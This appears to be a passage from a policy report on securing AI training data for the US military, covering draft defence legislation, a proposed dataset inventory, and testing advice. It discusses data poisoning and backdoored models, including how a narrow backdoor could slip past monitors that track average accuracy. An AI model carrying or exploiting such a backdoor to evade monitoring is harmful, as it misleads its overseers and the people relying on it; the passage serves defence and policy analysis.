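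The House Armed Services Committee's draft *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would create a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Pentagon. It defines a vulnerability as an exploitable weakness in an AI system or a related component. A poisoned dataset would arguably qualify, though the definition does not mention training data. Contractors and subcontractors at any level could report problems in good faith without retaliation from the Pentagon. A labeller who noticed colleagues entering false labels could use the programme to report them, but the draft does not clearly protect the labeller from retaliation by an employer.

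Under the same draft, from May, the Pentagon would aim to deploy new AI systems on its shared platforms within 30 days of their public release. The process would include supply chain risk assessments and a registry of each system's versions and security status. Thirty days is enough time to run tests and read a supplier's documents, but far too little to examine the trillions of words used to train a large language model, even if the supplier allowed it.

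### An inventory of models and datasets

A software bill of materials lists the components of a program. When someone finds a flaw in a widely used component, a buyer with these lists can quickly find which of its programs contain it. An AI bill of materials does the same for models and the datasets used to build them.

In June 2026, Representative Bynum of Oregon proposed barring the Pentagon from signing, renewing or extending any contract for goods or services that use AI unless the contractor first supplied an inventory of datasets (Bynum, 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). The inventory would give each dataset's name, version, supplier, creator, country of origin and processing history, along with an "integrity reference", such as a hash. The contractor would also have to deliver an updated copy within 48 hours of a request.

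Suppose researchers discover that in March somebody altered 300 pictures in a public collection of aerial images. The Pentagon could search its inventories for that collection and find four aircraft detectors trained on it. The hashes might show that three used the January copy, so only the fourth would need retraining. Without the inventories, officials would have to ask every supplier, and some might not know whether they had used the collection.

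The list can include only what the contractor knows. If a developer started from a public model whose makers never disclosed their data, the entry for that data would be nearly empty. The maker of a language model could truthfully write "web crawl", and the Pentagon would learn little about which pages were used. A country of origin is easy to give for ATRNet-STAR, which a Chinese military university published, but means little for pictures taken from websites all over the world.

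An inventory would also help an opponent who stole it, because it would name the public datasets that each system learned from. The opponent could download those datasets to train a better surrogate model. Bynum calls for strict access controls and for signing and hashing the inventories, but also suggests keeping them in central repositories, where one break-in could expose many systems.

Neither section 1512 nor section 1513 requires an AI bill of materials, though the Pentagon could include one in the framework it has to write. The table shows the status of each measure.

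| Measure | Status | Does it cover training data? |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 guidance | Advice | Yes, in detail |
| 2026 act, section 1512 | Law, requiring a Pentagon policy | Not by name |
| 2026 act, section 1513 | Law, requiring a framework and contract terms | Yes, including data poisoning |
| 2026 act, section 6602 | Law, requiring model contract terms for intelligence agencies | Yes, including rights to datasets |
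| 2027 House bill, incident reporting | Bill | Not by name |
| Bynum's AI bill of materials | Proposed amendment | Yes, dataset by dataset |

### Testing what the records cannot show

Even good records of where data came from don't show whether the data taught the model something false. The National Academies advised the US Air Force to start with ordinary cyber defence, because an opponent would probably need to break into a network before tampering with the data or the model. Testers should then measure the model's performance on examples held back from training, and again in the field. A red team should look for attacks that the routine tests would miss and report its findings to the testers.

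Testing a model on held-out examples reveals a general loss of accuracy only if those examples come from a sound source. MSTAR's test images had the same background flaw as its training images, so models that relied on the background still scored well. An air force would do better to test on images its own aircraft took somewhere else, though it would have to pay to collect and label them.

The National Academies also explain how to test whether the monitoring software they recommend can detect backdoors. The Air Force would plant a backdoor, trigger it and check whether the monitor detected it. The committee recommends such monitors for attacks that degrade overall performance, but a backdoor that hid a single launcher for ten minutes would hardly change the average, and people in the field might not know that the system had missed a launcher.

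Pentagon Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, already has the director of operational testing evaluate, under realistic conditions that include possible enemy action, the autonomous weapons that office oversees. The passage the House committee quotes covers how a weapon performs, not where its training data came from. The committee's draft for 2027 would revise the directive and set procedures for quickly fielding a system after a material change to its data.

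Sherman (2025) argues in *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, a brief for the Atlantic Council think tank, that much of the problem is familiar because training data sits on servers and moves across networks like any other data. Existing standards for access control, encryption and monitoring therefore already protect it from theft, and treating AI data as entirely new could lead governments to neglect these measures. Sherman also warns against focusing on one kind of data at a time, such as training data one year and model weights another.

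Sherman says existing standards do not handle data poisoning and backdoors well. Encrypting training data does not show whether its labels are true. To address both dangers, Sherman points to research on filtering data and testing models, which so far offers military buyers only partial protection.

The brief's other main recommendation, "Know Your Supplier", is that organisations should check the security of everyone who provides their data and models. This suits a contract such as Sequoia, where the NGA can question a named company about its staff. It is harder when the work passes through several companies. In Project Maven, there were three between the Pentagon and the online workers who labelled the images. To learn who had chosen the labels, the Pentagon would have had to trace the work through all three, and even CrowdFlower may have known little more about some workers than a username.
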